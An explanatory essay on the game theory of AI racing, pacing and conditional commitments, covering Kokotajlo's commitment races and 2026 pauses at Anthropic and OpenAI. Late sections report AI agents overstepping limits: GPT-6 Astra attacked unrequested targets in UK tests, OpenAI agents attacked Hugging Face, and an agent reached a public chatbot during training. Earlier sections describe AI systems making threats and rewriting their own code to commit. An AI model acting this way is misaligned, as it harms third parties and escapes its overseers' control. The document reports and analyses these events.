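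AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts the lead at about six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. The larger figure rests partly on an estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of roughly 13 months. Distillation appears to close about half of that gap, but evidence on distillation is scarce, so this estimate could be well off.

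If these estimates are roughly right, slowing the leader also slows the follower. Suppose American companies halve their speed and Chinese companies, with less to copy, fall to three-quarters of theirs (own illustration). A seven-month lead would shrink by a quarter of a month each month and disappear after 28 months. If Chinese companies kept their full speed, it would disappear after 14 months.

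If measures against distillation worked, Chinese companies would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would hold them back less. Weak security at American companies has a similar effect to distillation, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead when it mattered.

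ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies hold back finished models for longer to test them. This would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But the companies holding back models would still develop better ones internally, so the rule would not slow frontier development. Rivals would also have to wait longer to see what a firm had built.

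The estimates do not show how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, spoke to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Qian warns that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against slowing down, especially if people keep adding to the comparison other Chinese strengths, such as electricity supply or the number of engineers, that matter little to frontier models in the short term.

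Fudenberg and Koh's September model gives another reason for doubt. When their firms pace, the follower races until it catches up, so the leader must be willing to give up its lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, a leader at the safety level will slow down if it is less than about 0.29 ahead (own illustration). If it is further ahead, its rival would take too long to catch up, so the leader prefers to race forever. A bigger lead makes slowing down safer, but in this example it also makes the leader less willing to slow down. The result might change if the follower agreed to slow down before catching up, which would require the kind of verification called for in the letter.

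### Whether pacing protects the companies that are ahead

Some critics suspect that the leading companies support pacing because it would protect them from competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect existing firms and their profits.

In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, both firms earn 16 percent more by pacing than by racing (own illustration). That makes pacing easier to sustain, but it does not show that the public gains, because the models allow no new entrants and leave out customers' interests. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law, which is one reason for the companies to ask the government to organise the pacing.

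However, a company's profit motive is not evidence that the danger is small. If the effective hazard in the model is below the lower cutoff, identical firms earn more by racing, so they have no reason to want joint pacing. A real company might still want joint pacing if the rules held back its competitors more than itself.

Whether limits on AI development keep the leading companies ahead depends on how the government writes them. A limit on only the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A rule that froze every company where it stood would preserve the existing order. Expensive audits could too, if small companies had to pay for them long before they reached the frontier. AI Futures Project adds that a government could more easily abuse a limit based on experts' judgement of risk to punish a company it disliked. Fixed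 shares of computing power would make this harder, because the same percentages would apply to every frontier company.

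## The incentive to commit before the other side does

Two rivals can match each other's pace only while both are free to respond to what they see. But a side that would gain by committing first has an incentive to do so before the other can respond. In the earlier examples of leadership, one side could go first by assumption. If each side can choose when to commit, they may compete to commit earlier.

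In *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) studied two versions of this choice. In one, each firm announces whether it will set its output early or late, and must keep to it. In the earlier quantity example, a firm earns 18 by going early and 16 by going late if its rival goes late, and 16 and 9 respectively if its rival goes early (own illustration). Both firms therefore go early and set their outputs at the same time, so neither has the leader's advantage.

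Firms that compete on price may prefer to set their prices one after the other. In the earlier price example, with equal costs, each firm earns 18 if they choose at the same time. If one goes first, it charges slightly more and the other undercuts it, so the leader earns about 18.1 and the follower about 18.6 (own illustration). Both gain, but each would rather follow. Rivals agree on who goes first only if one prefers to lead and the other prefers to follow. For firms that compete on quantity, *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) confirms that moving at the same time is the usual outcome, although one firm leads under some narrower conditions.

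In Hamilton and Slutsky's other game, a firm either fixes its output early, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or waits to see what the rival has done. Either firm may lead while the other waits, or both may choose early. Both choosing early is less plausible, because a firm planning to produce 4 early could never do worse by waiting. But the game doesn't determine which firm leads. If both try to lead, each produces 6, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing.

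### When changing course becomes more expensive

In Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (2008), players become committed gradually. Two players announce what they will do on a fixed final date. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs more as that date approaches. In one example, an established firm decides whether to fight a newcomer, and the newcomer decides whether to enter. The game ends at time 20, and a change at time t costs t. The table gives the established firm's payoff first.

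| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Firm does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Suppose the newcomer has announced that it will enter and the firm has announced that it will fight. The firm would gain 3 by giving up the fight, so it won't give up after time 3. The newcomer would gain 10 by leaving, so it would still leave before time 10. The firm is therefore committed first. Even if the firm has announced that it won't fight, it can profitably change its mind until time 5, because fighting would drive the newcomer out and raise the firm's payoff from 5 to 10. The newcomer can foresee this, so it stays out from the start and the firm earns 12 without fighting.

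Neither fixed order of moves produces this result. If the newcomer had to make a single final choice first, it would enter. If the firm had to do so, it would fight and earn 10.

In a standoff, the side with less to gain from backing down becomes committed first. If the newcomer lost only 2 from a fight instead of 10, it would be committed after time 2, before the firm, and the firm would have to let it in (own illustration). Caruana and Einav give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which both invested in developing a very large passenger aircraft. Boeing's 747 was the closest substitute for the new aircraft, so Boeing had more to lose from competition between the two projects. Boeing withdrew, and Airbus launched the A380.

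A player may also give up part of its payoff to delay its final choice. In another of the paper's examples, one player has an action that is better for it whatever the other does, but choosing it immediately would provoke a response that leaves it with a payoff of only 1. It therefore starts with the worse action, and the other player's best response is to cooperate. At time 7, when the other player can no longer profitably change, it switches to the better action and earns 13, less 7 for the delay, which leaves 6.

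Caruana and Einav prove that when two players can revise their plans often enough, the exact order of their moves almost never matters. It can matter with three or more players, or when the two players are identical and so become committed at the same moment. These results require that each player see the other's announcements and face only a small penalty for backing out early on.

### When both sides commit unseen

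Without those safeguards, two sides can commit to a collision. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or throw away the steering wheel. Suppose each gets 3 if both yield and 0 if they crash (own illustration). If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A driver who is seen throwing away the wheel first gets 4, because the other then does best to yield.

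Now suppose neither driver can see whether the other still has a steering wheel. If each throws the wheel away with probability p, throwing it away earns 4(1 − p) on average and yielding earns 3(1 − p) + p. These are equal when p is one half. The drivers then crash one time in four, and each earns 2 on average, less than the 3 each would earn if both yielded.

Making the crash worse raises both drivers' expected payoffs in this equilibrium, assuming both know how bad it would be. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −8, each throws away the wheel only one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of 2.8.

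Bargaining can fail in the same way, as when Schelling's buyer and seller each mail a binding final offer before receiving the other's. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, negotiators make demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Each may make an aggressive demand, hoping the other will find it easier to give way. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen built on this model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), where attempting to commit slightly reduces a negotiator's payoff and may fail.

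Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units (own illustration). If neither is committed, they split it equally. If only one is committed, it takes everything, and if both are, they get nothing. The table shows what happens when both try to commit. The last column does not subtract the cost of trying.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Trying is worthwhile if it costs less than | Chance that bargaining fails | Each side's expected share |
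|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 64% | 18 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 90% | 4.9 |

If one side succeeds in committing, the other gets nothing whether or not it also tries, so trying loses it only the cost of the attempt. If the rival fails, the attempt may win everything. Both sides therefore try to commit, and more reliable commitment devices make bargaining more likely to fail. If attempts always succeed, a side that is sure the other will commit has no reason to try, so one side may take everything without conflict. But there is also an equilibrium in which both sides usually commit and bargaining usually fails.

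*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) applies this kind of model to states that send soldiers into disputed territory to strengthen their bargaining position. In the 1750s, France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to support their claims to it. Local decision makers acted in ways neither government had foreseen, French and British forces clashed, and neither side could back down. According to a historian cited in the survey, neither government had wanted a war.

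The damage is smaller if commitments wear off. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), both sides start with incompatible demands but reach agreement once one side's commitment has decayed. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the agreement. Voting rules matter when there are more than two parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that requiring unanimous consent always allows an inefficient outcome, whereas majority rule does not, likely because a majority can leave out a member who demands too much.

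Laboratory participants did much better than these models predict. In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), pairs of participants divided €12. One proposed a split, and the other could accept or reject it. A rejection left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A self-interested responder should have demanded €10, but most responders demanded about half. In another version, both participants could commit at the same time, and both usually committed to an equal split. In later rounds, almost no money went to waste in either version, while bargaining without commitments still often failed.

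Both participants could see that €6 each was the obvious fair division, but two governments or companies dividing control over a technology may not have a fair division that is obvious to both.

### Committing before looking

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could commit too early for similar reasons. He was writing about consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by the expected results of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would have worse results. It also makes threats when it expects the victim to give in. Concern for its reputation may restrain it, but less so when the stakes are high.

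If both sides are like this, whoever commits first can largely control the other. Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean before learning of the other's commitment, not earlier in time. An agent that works out its rival's commitment before deciding what to do has in effect moved second.

Learning can therefore weaken an agent's position. Suppose a driver in the game of chicken sees that the other driver has no steering wheel. The first driver yields and gets 1 instead of crashing and getting 0, so looking helps when the other driver's choice is fixed. But if the other driver can predict that the first will look and then yield, they will throw away their wheel. A driver known to have thrown away the wheel without looking would get 4 against an opponent who responds to incentives.

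Each agent therefore has to weigh the benefit of further thought against the risk of learning too much before it commits. Kokotajlo concludes that agents will commit sooner than they otherwise would, although all of them would gain if everyone thought for longer. The result can be disastrous when commitments made in ignorance are incompatible.

In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they have 100 hours of computing time to divide, and B can use at most 50 of them (own illustration). The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 66.7 hours and B gets 33.3. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash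 solution, they demand 116.7 hours in total. Each demand is unfair by the other system's definition, and neither system can back out of its commitment to punish the other.

Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone than people to committing before the other side does, because they could bind themselves by altering their own code. Other agents might verify the change, and some AI systems might be too powerful for a victim to punish. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

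### Would capable agents fall into the trap?

A capable agent could refuse to reward early commitments. In a game of chicken, if everyone knows that the agent will crash into any driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, a driver who cares about consequences will keep the wheel. But this policy does not deter a rival that has already committed, or one that did not consider how others would respond.

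Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on how common such rivals are. Suppose a fraction f of rivals throw away the wheel whatever happens, while the rest do so only if the agent would give in (own illustration). An agent that gives in always gets 1. One that refuses gets 3 from the rivals it deters and 0 from the others, so refusal is better if f is below two-thirds. If a crash gives −10 instead of 0, refusal is better only if f is below about 15 percent. An agent dealing with unfamiliar rivals may not know whether f is low enough.

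Refusing unreasonable demands is itself a commitment, and the agent must decide in advance which demands are unreasonable. The two AI systems with different ideas of fairness were both trying to resist bullying. Kokotajlo accepts that an AI system foolish enough to rush into a commitment might also be too foolish to do much harm, but he would not rely on this.

Others suggest that updateless agents would avoid the race. An updateless agent follows the policy it judged best before it observed anything. If that policy is to crash into anyone who has thrown away the wheel, the agent will still follow it after learning that a rival has done so. It can therefore observe its rival without weakening its position, so it has no reason to act before observing.

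Kokotajlo replies that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent has an incentive to become updateless early too. No real agent can work out all the consequences of its policy in advance, so it must decide how long to study game theory and its possible rivals before settling on a policy. If it settles too soon, it may commit to something foolish, but if it waits, it may learn about a rival's commitment before making its own. Two updateless agents can also clash if each initially believed that the other would probably yield. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to it.

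People make fewer devastating threats than the argument might suggest, even though many of them respond to incentives. Reputation, laws and the difficulty of binding oneself for life help restrain them. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems may lack these restraints, and that people still make brutal threats and get into costly fights, especially where there is no government.

### A solution and its flaw

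A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed that each agent commit to a moderate demand before it studies the other. If their demands overlap slightly, each agent destroys a limited part of the other's share, so a small misjudgment causes only a limited loss.

In the post's example, each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above the remaining 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. Losses grow quickly as the demands rise. Under the same rule, both would keep 35 percent if each demanded 55, and nothing if each demanded two-thirds (own illustration).

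The post's author at first expected the idea to work, but within days reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, to give in to any rival that committed before it could have known about the exception. The exception appears to have no downside, because it cannot encourage a rival that doesn't know about it. But if other agents reason this way, an agent that rushes into an extreme demand without considering their response will get what it wants, which restarts the race to commit without thinking.

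A reader replied that refusing extreme demands might still deter such agents, because even a simple agent may be able to guess how others decide. The author found this plausible but was unsure. The proposal may still stop a small disagreement from becoming a disaster, which is a more modest claim than the one in its title.

### Changing how commitments work

Agents could agree on a delay before any commitment becomes binding. Suppose a shared registry records when each commitment arrives, lets its maker withdraw it for a fixed period, and allows only the later of two commitments to depend on the earlier one (own illustration). If both drivers register a promise not to yield, the second can promise to withdraw its own if the first does not. The first driver then gets 4 and the second gets 1, instead of both crashing. They could also use the delay to find a better deal, such as both yielding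 and the second driver paying the first 1.5, which gives them 4.5 and 1.5.

Such a registry reduces the danger of crossed commitments but not the incentive to commit first. It also fails if an agent can bind itself elsewhere, or secretly pay someone to hold it to its promise. The second driver may also refuse to withdraw, betting that the first will back down.

Another remedy is to make each side's commitment depend on the other's. Suppose each driver can adopt the rule "yield if the other has adopted this same rule, otherwise go straight" (own illustration). If both adopt it, each gets 3. If only one does, that driver goes straight and the other gets at most 1. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) develops a general model of such commitments that avoids the circular reasoning of each side waiting for the other to decide. In two-player games, these commitments can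 support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

That flexibility is also a weakness, because the players still have to agree on an outcome. One driver might insist on a coin toss to decide whether both yield or only the other driver does, which gives the first driver 3.5 on average and the other 2. If the other driver insists on the reverse, and both go straight when their rules don't match, they crash. Each driver again wants to fix its rule first.

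Private information creates a separate obstacle. According to Baliga and Sjöström, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when states have private information about their military strength, even if they can sign binding treaties. A strong state will demand more than a weak one, and a weak state will imitate it unless doing so brings some risk of war. Disclosure would help, but a state that reveals its capabilities may also reveal how to defeat them. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton model agents that can each make their disclosure depend on what the other has committed to do. This can produce efficient agreements under some conditions, but the agents must be able to verify what they are told. Two computer programs might do so by inspecting each other's code, but verification would be much harder for two governments. Even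 full information would not settle which of two definitions of fairness to use.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for people who delegate decisions to representatives, such as AI systems. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that both sides do at least as well as they would have under the original instructions, whatever the outcome would have been. The sides therefore do not need to agree on how likely conflict is or who would win.

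In the game of chicken, the drivers could agree to replace a full crash with a minor collision worth 0.8 to each of them (own illustration). If their representatives are instructed to keep treating a collision as worth 0, they make the same choices as before, and each side's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.2. But if the representatives respond to the milder collision, each throws away the wheel five times in six, they collide 69 percent of the time, and each side's expected payoff falls to 1.33. Making conflict less harmful therefore helps only if it does not make the representatives more aggressive, and each side needs evidence that the other's representative will follow the same instruction. The sides also have to agree before their representatives commit themselves, because after that neither may be free to accept the agreement.

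## Promises that take effect when a threshold is reached

A conditional commitment requires nothing of an actor until a capability threshold is reached, whereas throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken binds the driver immediately. For several years, AI companies have promised to pause or add safeguards if their models become dangerous enough, and events in 2026 tested some of those promises.

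Rivals can agree on such a promise more easily before they know who will lead. Suppose two companies are racing, and a rule would make the leader pause at the threshold until safety research catches up (own illustration). The table gives each company's expected payoff, including the harm it would suffer in a disaster.

| | Leader | Follower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Leader must pause | 5 | 3 | 4 |

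If each company is equally likely to lead, each expects 4 with the rule and 3 without it, so both sign. A company that is already ahead would lose 2 by signing, so it refuses. Before either is ahead, a company will sign if it thinks its chance of leading is below two-thirds. If both companies put their own chance at 70 percent, which cannot be right for both, neither will sign.

People who disagree about the danger can also sign the same promise. If pausing would cost $3 billion, signing has an expected cost of $150 million for a company that sees a 5 percent chance of ever having to pause, and $1.5 billion for one that sees a 50 percent chance (illustrative figures). The second company also has more reason to want its rivals bound, though. But a company convinced the threshold is far away can sign without ever planning to comply.

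Another reason for governments to decide early is that laws take time to write. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature that passes a conditional law in advance does not have to spend time writing one after the danger appears.

### The parts of a conditional promise

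A conditional promise needs a trigger, a way to measure it, a required response, a deadline and a penalty. The table shows how each could fail for a company that promises to pause if its model learns to break into computer networks (own illustration).

| Part | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can break into a well-defended company network unaided | Nobody has agreed what "well-defended" means |
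| Measurement | An outside laboratory tests each model on 20 simulated networks | The testers fail to bring out the model's full ability |
| Response | The company stops training larger models | It makes the model more capable without making it larger |
| Deadline | The pause starts within seven days and lasts until the laboratory approves new safeguards | The company disputes the result and keeps training meanwhile |
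| Penalty | The company forfeits a bond | The bond is worth less than the sales it would lose by pausing |

When the threshold arrives, a company that cares only about profit compares the penalty with what it would gain by breaking the promise. If it would gain G and has a chance q of having to pay a penalty P, it keeps the promise only if

q × P > G

As a hypothetical example, suppose pausing would cost the company $3 billion. A $4 billion bond is enough to make it pause if the company is at least 75 percent likely to lose the bond by continuing. If the trigger is vague and the company has an even chance of successfully arguing that it wasn't met, the company expects to lose only $2 billion by continuing, so it breaks the promise.

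| Gain from breaking the promise ($ billion) | Chance of paying the penalty | Penalty must exceed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3 |
| 3 | 80% | 3.75 |
| 3 | 40% | 7.5 |
| 9 | 40% | 22.5 |

The parties have to set the penalty years before they know how much a party could gain by breaking the promise. A fixed bond that looked large at the start may be too small if the model turns out to be worth three times what anyone expected. A penalty set as a share of the model's revenue would grow with that gain.

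Most promises by AI companies aren't backed by a bond, so the main penalty for breaking one is damage to the company's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way reputation can influence companies through recruitment. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would give the other companies a false idea of its importance. Reputational damage is also a weak penalty at the threshold itself, where a company may gain more from going ahead than it could lose in recruitment.

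### The temptation to revise

An actor may want to abandon its promise even if it is well informed and means well. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), shows this with the example of a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, because protecting the houses would cost more than having them there is worth. The government announces that it will not build dams and levees. But people expect that the government will find it best to protect the houses once enough are standing, so they build anyway, and the government then pays for the levees.

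The government makes the best choice available at each date, yet it ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its plan. Kydland and Prescott therefore argued for rules that are hard to change quickly, rather than policies that officials can revise whenever it seems best.

An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose it warns that it will shut down any model that fails a safety test (own illustration). If hospitals and banks come to depend on a model before it fails, shutting it down would cause serious harm, so the regulator makes an exception. Companies that foresee this have a reason to sign up hospitals quickly and less reason to worry about the test. The regulator could make its threat more credible by requiring hospitals to keep a second system ready, which would make a shutdown less harmful.

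### How much freedom to keep

An actor who makes a rule that nobody can change can't adjust it if they later learn something important. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) studied this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. In their model, a person deciding how much to save will later learn how much they need to spend, but will also be tempted to spend too much. Nobody else can check whether a request for more money comes from need or temptation. The best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. Under conditions that the paper identifies, this minimum is the only restriction the plan needs, and the person can freely choose to save more.

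The same idea can also apply to the length of a pause. Suppose a company will learn at the threshold whether it needs to pause for two, six or ten months, each equally likely (own illustration). By then, competition will make it want to pause for three months less than it should. Suppose also that harm grows with the square of the error, so a pause four months too short is four times as bad as one two months too short.

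| Rule agreed in advance | Pause if 2, 6 or 10 months are needed | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Company decides at the threshold | 0, 3, 7 | 7.3 |
| Always six months | 6, 6, 6 | 10.7 |
| At least four months | 4, 4, 7 | 5.7 |

The minimum works best here because it limits how far the company can give in to the temptation to shorten the pause, while still allowing a longer one. If competition instead made the company want to pause for six months less than it should, the best minimum would be six months, and the company would never choose to pause for longer. A company should therefore keep less freedom to set the length of the pause when it is more tempted to shorten it.

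### If-then commitments and coordinated pausing

Holden Karnofsky (2024) argued for applying conditional promises to AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. Under the commitments he describes, if a model has a specified dangerous ability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide someone without expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model.

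Karnofsky argued that such promises let companies prepare for serious risks without slowing work that is still safe. They also give companies a list of safeguards to build before they need them. He expected voluntary promises to serve as trials for later regulation, and acknowledged that the early versions were immature. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

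If only one company makes such a promise, it may lose its lead by keeping it. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed a remedy in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They then study the ability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

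Suppose a developer four months ahead of its nearest rival finds a dangerous ability in its new model that takes three months to make safe. Pausing alone would cut its lead to one month, but it would keep all four if everyone paused. It would still lose three months of sales from the new model, so it would have some reason to hide the result, but much less than if it had to pause alone.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, in which developers respond to public pressure, sign an agreement with each other (if antitrust law allows it), hire the same auditor, or obey a law. A shared auditor makes it harder for a developer to hide a failed test, though someone still has to make the developer stop.

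*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) examines who should face penalties. In its model, companies choose between developing safely and taking risks to go faster, and over time they copy the strategies that earn the most. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, companies take risks even though everyone would be better off if they developed safely. When the risk is low, society gains more from faster development, so punishing every company that takes risks does harm.

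Han and colleagues found that voluntary pledges could produce safe behaviour where it matters while leaving companies free to move quickly where the danger is small. Companies choose whether to sign, and other companies or an institution punish only those that sign and then break their word. The result depends on someone being able to detect and punish a broken pledge. It also comes from modelling a population of companies that learn by imitation, whereas only a handful of companies are near the AI frontier, and they may reach a dangerous threshold only once.

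### Vague triggers and late tests

Critics of if-then commitments point out that a company can often decide for itself whether the "if" has happened. Terms such as "meaningful help" to an attacker are open to interpretation. Even a well-defined test can be inconclusive, because although a high score proves that a model has an ability, a low score may only mean that the testers prompted it in the wrong way. A company can avoid part of this problem by acting as soon as it can no longer rule the ability out, but it will then sometimes add safeguards that it did not need.

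Tests can also come too late. Suppose a model's ability to find software flaws doubles every four months, testers check it every two months, and safeguards take six months to build. Up to eight months could pass between the model crossing the trigger and the safeguards being ready, and its ability would quadruple in that time. The company would therefore have to set the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level. A lower trigger will produce more false alarms, which will make the company more tempted to revise it.

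Testing a model just before its public release is too late if the model is already dangerous inside the company. Amodei's November essay proposes a law to deal with this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend), monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.

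If a company chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promise. Amodei wants companies to give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could report a broken promise, but could punish one only if a law or contract gave them that power.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. An important part of the policy worked in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons, so it added stronger security and filters without waiting for proof.

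In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model was above or below a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the strongest security measures in the old policy were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

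The difficulty of testing is the kind of new information that a good rule should allow for. Competition is harder to count as new information, because Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company honors it despite pressure to keep up with them. But the models of shared danger described earlier support part of Anthropic's argument. A company that stops alone may reduce the danger very little if its rivals carry on. A promise to pause if the other leading companies did the same would have been easier to keep.

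When Anthropic dropped the promise, it had not announced that any model had reached the threshold that would require a pause, so the promise had never taken effect. Nobody outside the company could have prevented the change. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But developers may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. A fine of that size would also be trivial compared with a pause that cost billions.

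### OpenAI at its Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In the version published in April 2025, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

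On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

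The trigger therefore had some effect. OpenAI acted while the result was still uncertain, and it restricted the dangerous ability when it released the model. But OpenAI also wrote the standard for adequate safeguards and decided that its own safeguards met it. The company's board could have objected. California could also have fined OpenAI for breaking its published framework, but a court would have had to decide what "adequate" meant.

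Weak safeguards could have serious consequences. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets it had not been asked to attack, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Protecting the public therefore depends heavily on the filters, and on nobody stealing a copy of the model that runs without them.

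It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's caution in August came from the framework. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Axios tied the training pause to that attack in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Incidents are clearer triggers than test scores, but they can prompt a pause only after something has gone wrong.

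### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it announced a pause that no public promise required. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company would hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security than it had yet reached. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart.

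Anthropic will extend its delay in training a new AI model if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). This conditional promise has a clear response and a review date, but Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is sufficient. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Staff found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. This suggests the company used the time, but the count does not show how serious the problems were or how many remain.

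Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next one, to stop each model from immediately speeding up the development of its successor. An inspector could check this promise more easily than most because it depends on dates and computer records, not on a judgment about how dangerous a model is. METR, which agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, might be able to check it.

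Amodei recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company. One would expect a company to choose a shorter wait for itself when waiting puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that do not wait. Diario TI notes that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also says that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

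Amodei's proposed law would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the levels, and the essay gives no figures. The law would supply the outside enforcer that Anthropic's own promises lack. In the same essay, Amodei writes that he believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise has no test, deadline or penalty, and the company itself decides when it applies.

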